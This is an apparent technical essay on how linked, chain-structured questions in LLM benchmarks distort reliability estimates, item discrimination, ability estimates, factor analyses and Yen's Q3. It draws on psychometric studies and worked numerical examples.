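When a system's strict success rate is zero, the ordinary formula gives a misleading standard error of zero. If a system finishes none of 100 independent chains, the simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives an upper limit of 3.6% on its success rate. Benchmarks where no system finishes a chain could report such a limit instead of only a zero.

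### Agreement within chains and reliability

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between test-takers. A common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, is higher when the questions correlate more strongly. Linked questions correlate partly because one answer depends on another, so alpha overestimates the test's reliability.

Suppose a test has ten chains of four questions. Across test-takers, answers correlate at 0.1 between chains and 0.4 within a chain. Alpha is 0.85 if the tester enters the 40 questions separately and 0.69 if the tester enters ten chain scores. The lower figure is right for predicting results on new material, because scores on this test would correlate at 0.69 with scores on a test of ten new chains. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer made this argument about reading tests in 1991, treating the questions on each passage as one unit.

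Splitting a test in half to see whether the halves agree can be misleading for the same reason. In this example, the halves correlate at 0.81 when each gets two questions from every chain, but only at 0.53 when each gets five whole chains. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also checked its rankings on random halves and found rank correlations of at least 0.94 for plain accuracy. That was a fair check because its benchmarks had separate questions, but on a benchmark of chains, the same procedure would split most chains between the halves.

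### Questions that seem too informative

Statistical models estimate a question's discrimination partly from how well its answers agree with the answers to other questions, so linked questions seem to discriminate better than they do.

Suppose a test has four separate questions and one chain of four. All eight are equally related to ability, and answers correlate at 0.6 within the chain and 0.1 for every other pair. Each separate question then correlates at 0.17 with the total of the other seven, while each chain question correlates at 0.58. A model that estimates discrimination would give the chain questions much more weight, and its ability estimate would largely measure success on that one chain.

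Edwards, Houts and Cai (2017), in *A Diagnostic Procedure to Detect Departures from Local Independence*, propose removing one question at a time and checking whether the estimates for the others change. In the example, removing one chain question lowers the estimate for the other three from 0.58 to 0.51 but leaves the separate questions almost unchanged. The tester can use such shifts to identify which questions are linked.

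Inflated discrimination matters most in adaptive tests, which use earlier results to choose the next question. The procedure in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* discards questions whose correlation with the total score is below 0.1. It then repeatedly picks at random from the five most informative remaining questions until the standard error of the ability estimate is low enough. If the question bank contained chains, such a procedure would tend to favour chain questions and stop too early, because it would count each linked answer as independent evidence.

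### Stretched and biased estimates of ability

Counting linked answers as independent can make equally able systems appear to differ in ability. Suppose many systems take a test made up of ten chains of four questions. On each chain, every system has a 50% chance of getting all four answers right and otherwise gets all four wrong. Chance alone then gives their scores a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. A statistical model that treats the 40 answers as independent predicts only 7.9 points from chance, so anyone relying on it would wrongly attribute the extra spread to differences in ability.

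Spray and Ackerman (1987), in *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality*, measured such effects in simulated exams. They generated 12 sets of answers from 1,000 test-takers to 50 questions, with one underlying ability. In ten of the sets, some questions formed sequences in which each answer depended on the one before. If a test-taker would normally get a question right with probability P, the rules were:

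P(right after a wrong answer) = α × P

P(wrong after a right answer) = β × (1 − P)

If α and β are both 1, the answers are independent, and if both are 0, each answer matches the one before. An α of 0 is a strict gate, so anyone who gets one question wrong also gets the next one wrong. The table shows six of the sets, with the conditional chances of a correct answer to a question where that chance would normally be 50%. Errors are in standard deviations of ability.

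| Right after a wrong answer | Right after a right answer | Linked questions | Average error in ability | Standard deviation of errors | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none | −0.009 | 0.235 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 50% | 6 | −0.025 | 0.246 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | −0.051 | 0.257 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 90% | 3 | −0.003 | 0.251 | 1.71 |
| 0% | 60% | 8 | −0.130 | 0.280 | 3.17 |
| 0% | 100% | 6 | −0.017 | 0.286 | 3.56 |

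Spray and Ackerman conclude that ignoring dependence generally leads to underestimates of ability. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because the average error is clearly negative when a wrong answer lowers the chance of getting the next question right more than a right answer raises it, as with a gate. When the two effects are equal, the average error is close to zero, even if each answer simply copies the last.

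The program underestimated ability because it fixed each question's difficulty at its standalone value. An average test-taker's expected score on the 8 linked questions is about 4 without the gate and about 1.2 with it, and this shortfall lowered the ability estimate. If the program had estimated the difficulties from the same data, its estimates for later questions would have been higher, and much of the average bias would probably have disappeared.

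With mild dependence, the errors were hardly larger than with none. But at most 14 of the 50 questions in each test were linked. A benchmark made entirely of chains would have no majority of independent questions to dilute the effect. Spray and Ackerman were also concerned about short adaptive tests, where a single sequence could make up much of the evidence.

Sideridis (2011), in *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability*, warns of the opposite bias, that ignoring positive dependence inflates ability estimates. The evidence there is much more limited. The study modeled 94 psychology students' results on five tangram puzzles, with and without a term for the link between two of the puzzles. Adding the term lowered the estimated difficulty of the later puzzle, but the effect on estimated ability appears only in graphs. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the kind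 of link and on which values the analyst holds fixed, so neither study supports a general correction up or down.

### A second dimension that isn't a skill

Researchers often use factor analysis or principal component analysis to find out how many abilities a test measures. These methods look for groups of questions whose answers vary together. Answers in a chain of linked questions vary together, so the chain can look like a separate ability.

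The last column of the table gives the size of the second-largest component in Spray and Ackerman's data, where 1 is the variation of a single question. The largest component was about 17 in every row. The second was below 1 without dependence and rose to 3.17 with the strict gate, although the simulation had only one ability. Linked questions near the end of the sequence were more strongly tied to this false component, with values rising from 0.29 for the first question to about 0.64 for the sixth and seventh.

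A wide range of question difficulty can also produce a false component. In another simulated set, the answers were independent but the questions varied widely in difficulty, and the second component was 2.08.

Real physics tests show a similar pattern. The Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE) has many blocks of questions, with each block built around one scenario. Yang, Zabriskie and Stewart (2019), in *Multidimensional item response theory and the force and motion conceptual evaluation*, analysed 4,528 students' answers and found that models with 5, 9 or 10 factors fitted best, depending on the criterion. In most of these models, the blocks appeared as factors. Interpreting such a factor as a distinct piece of physics knowledge would be risky.

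Blocks are less common in the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), another mechanics test. According to *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), 13 of the FCI's 30 questions are in blocks. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) found many of the test's strongest correlations inside the blocks and noted that an early error in a block can cause later ones. Some dependence comes from overlapping skills, which a model with several abilities can represent. Checks for the remaining dependence find only a little in the FCI but a significant amount in the FMCE. Adding abilities to the model may therefore not be enough for the FMCE if each question is scored separately.

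### Yen's Q3

The usual check for dependence between two questions is Yen's Q3, which measures whether their answers still vary together after allowing for ability. It takes three steps:

1. Fit an IRT model and calculate each test-taker's predicted chance of success on each question.
2. Subtract that chance from the actual answer (1 or 0). The difference is called the residual.
3. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation between their residuals across test-takers.

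Suppose systems of equal ability answer two questions linked by a strict gate. Half pass the first question, and half of those pass the second, so the predicted chances of passing are 0.5 and 0.25. A system that fails both has residuals of −0.5 and −0.25, and one that passes both has residuals of 0.5 and 0.75, so the signs match in both cases. Only systems that pass the first question and fail the second have residuals of opposite signs, 0.5 and −0.25. Across all the systems, Q3 is 0.58.

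Many researchers examine any pair with a Q3 above 0.2 or below −0.2, but this threshold is a convention, and a pair beyond it isn't necessarily a problem. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found three pairs of chained questions in an astronomy test that were beyond the threshold, and merged each pair into one question with several possible scores. Another question had high Q3 values with several others for no clear reason. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) found two pairs beyond the threshold, at 0.24 and −0.23, but kept all four questions because their content seemed different enough.

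Negative leftover correlations can be a by-product of positive ones. The model estimates ability from the same answers it then compares with its predictions, so each test-taker's residuals roughly balance out. If answers within a chain agree more than expected, answers from different chains must agree slightly less. Skuza (2018), in *Local item independence in large scale international assessments*, studied leftover correlations in five rounds of PISA and considers this the more likely explanation for most of the negative dependence there. Sharing a text also didn't reliably predict dependence, since some groups of questions with a common text showed none and some questions from different groups were dependent.

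### Why an average near zero says little about chains

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 for five benchmarks, based on results from thousands of models. The right-hand columns show values adjusted for the average across all pairs.

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile | Pairs above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% |
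| ARC | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% |

The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well, and that shared templates or topics probably explain the exceptions. This is plausible for benchmarks of separate questions, but the mean across question pairs is weak evidence for it. With many questions, that mean stays close to zero because almost every pair is unrelated and because the residuals balance out.

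A benchmark of 100 chains of four questions has 79,800 pairs of questions, of which only 600, or 0.75%, are from the same chain. If all 600 had a Q3 of 0.5 and the rest averaged zero, the overall mean would be 0.0038, about the same as HellaSwag's. Even the 99th percentile might not reflect them, because they make up less than 1% of the pairs. To check for dependence within chains, a tester should report Q3 for those pairs separately.

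The 0.20 threshold also works only with enough test-takers. With about 3,500 independent ones, chance would rarely move Q3 by more than a few hundredths. But *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so they aren't independent. The models behind the Q3 figures probably aren't independent either, because the data come from an earlier version of the same leaderboard.

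### Rubrics and collections of benchmarks

With fewer responses, chance can produce large values of Q3, so a fixed threshold would flag many harmless pairs. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They tested the rubrics that a judge model uses to mark open-ended answers, and had only 48 responses to each prompt.

For each pair of criteria, they estimated the quality of a response using only the other criteria, so that the two verdicts being tested didn't affect the estimate. They then simulated data in which local independence held exactly, ran the same analysis on it, and used the results to decide how large a value had to be to count as evidence of dependence.

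The average leftover correlation was no higher than in the simulated data (0.045 compared with 0.061). But among pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, 13.7% to 23.5% had unusually high positive leftover correlations, depending on the dataset, compared with 10.3% to 12.2% expected by chance. Among pairs with the least similar wording, the share was close to chance.

Much of the remaining dependence therefore seems to come from criteria that nearly repeat each other. But the analysis sorts pairs by similarity of wording, so it could miss cases where an answer must meet one criterion to meet another. "Identifies the bug" and "gives a working repair" share few words. If the second depended on the first, the pair would still be grouped with the dissimilar pairs, where many unrelated pairs could make that dependence hard to detect.

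Hardy and colleagues looked for dependence between questions across the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from over 4,000 models. They compared six theories of how the underlying abilities fit together, including a single general ability and a general ability plus one for each benchmark. All six left some relationships between questions unexplained. Flexible statistical models also fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit doesn't show that each benchmark measures a distinct skill. These diagnostics don't identify what causes the unexplained relationships.

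### A gate or a second skill

A correlation between residuals doesn't show whether the first answer affects the second, the second affects the first, or another skill affects both. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) uses Chen and Thissen's distinction between underlying dependence, which comes from an ability missing from the model, and surface dependence, which comes from close similarity in the questions' content or position. It notes that the usual measures don't specifically target surface dependence. A gate differs from both because one answer directly affects another, but a high Q3 could result from any of the three.

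Two hypothetical groups of systems show why. In the first, every system has a 50% chance of passing a gate question, and those that pass have a 50% chance of passing the next question. In the second, there is no gate, but only half the systems know the programming language used in the test. Those systems always pass the first question and have a 50% chance of passing the second, while the rest fail both.

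In both groups, a quarter of the systems pass both questions, a quarter pass only the first and half fail both. Q3 is 0.58 for both groups if the model leaves out knowledge of the language. No analysis of these two columns of answers could tell the groups apart, however many systems the tester added.

Answers to other questions might help distinguish a real skill from a false component, since knowledge of the language should also matter elsewhere in the test. In Spray and Ackerman's simulation, later answers were more strongly tied to the false component. That pattern is another clue, but a skill that matters more in later steps could also produce it.

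A more direct test is a supplied-answer run, in which the tester gives every system the correct first answer. The pass rate on the second question should then rise from 25% to 50% in the group with a gate and stay at 25% in the group with a missing skill. The supplied answer must not teach the language or reveal the solution, or the second group would improve too.

### When rankings survive

Under ordinary scoring, mild dependence often doesn't change which system comes out ahead if every system answers the same chains and every answer has equal weight. A system's expected average score depends only on its chance of success on each question, not on how the answers vary together. Under the same conditions, the Rasch model also ranks systems by their number of right answers, whether or not those answers are independent. *Local Dependence*, part of the guide to the Rasch analysis program Winsteps,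 says that dependence usually squeezes or stretches the ability scale but has little effect on cut-off points expressed as raw scores.

As a simple check, the guide also suggests analysing the data twice, once with the linked questions separate and once with them merged into a single question with partial credit, and comparing the ability estimates. If the order of the estimates barely changes and the tester cares only about the order, the simpler analysis may be good enough.

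Even then, an observed ranking is less certain than it looks. Suppose one system's true success rate is four points higher than another's. The weaker system would finish ahead about 5% of the time if the standard error of the difference were 2.5 points, and about 17% of the time if it were 4.2 points, as in the chain example.

The defence is weaker when the scoring model gives some questions more weight or when systems answer different questions. Inflated discrimination can then favour whichever systems do well on a few chains. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found that 23% to 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by estimated ability instead of accuracy. Dependence probably wasn't the main reason, but the result shows how much weighting can change a ranking.

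Hardy and colleagues found that adjusting a leaderboard can matter most at the very top. Their adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Their adjustment also accounted for model size, training methods and who submitted each model, so these changes can't be attributed to dependence alone. For a leaderboard of chains, the tester could isolate the effect of dependence by changing only how the analysis groups the answers.
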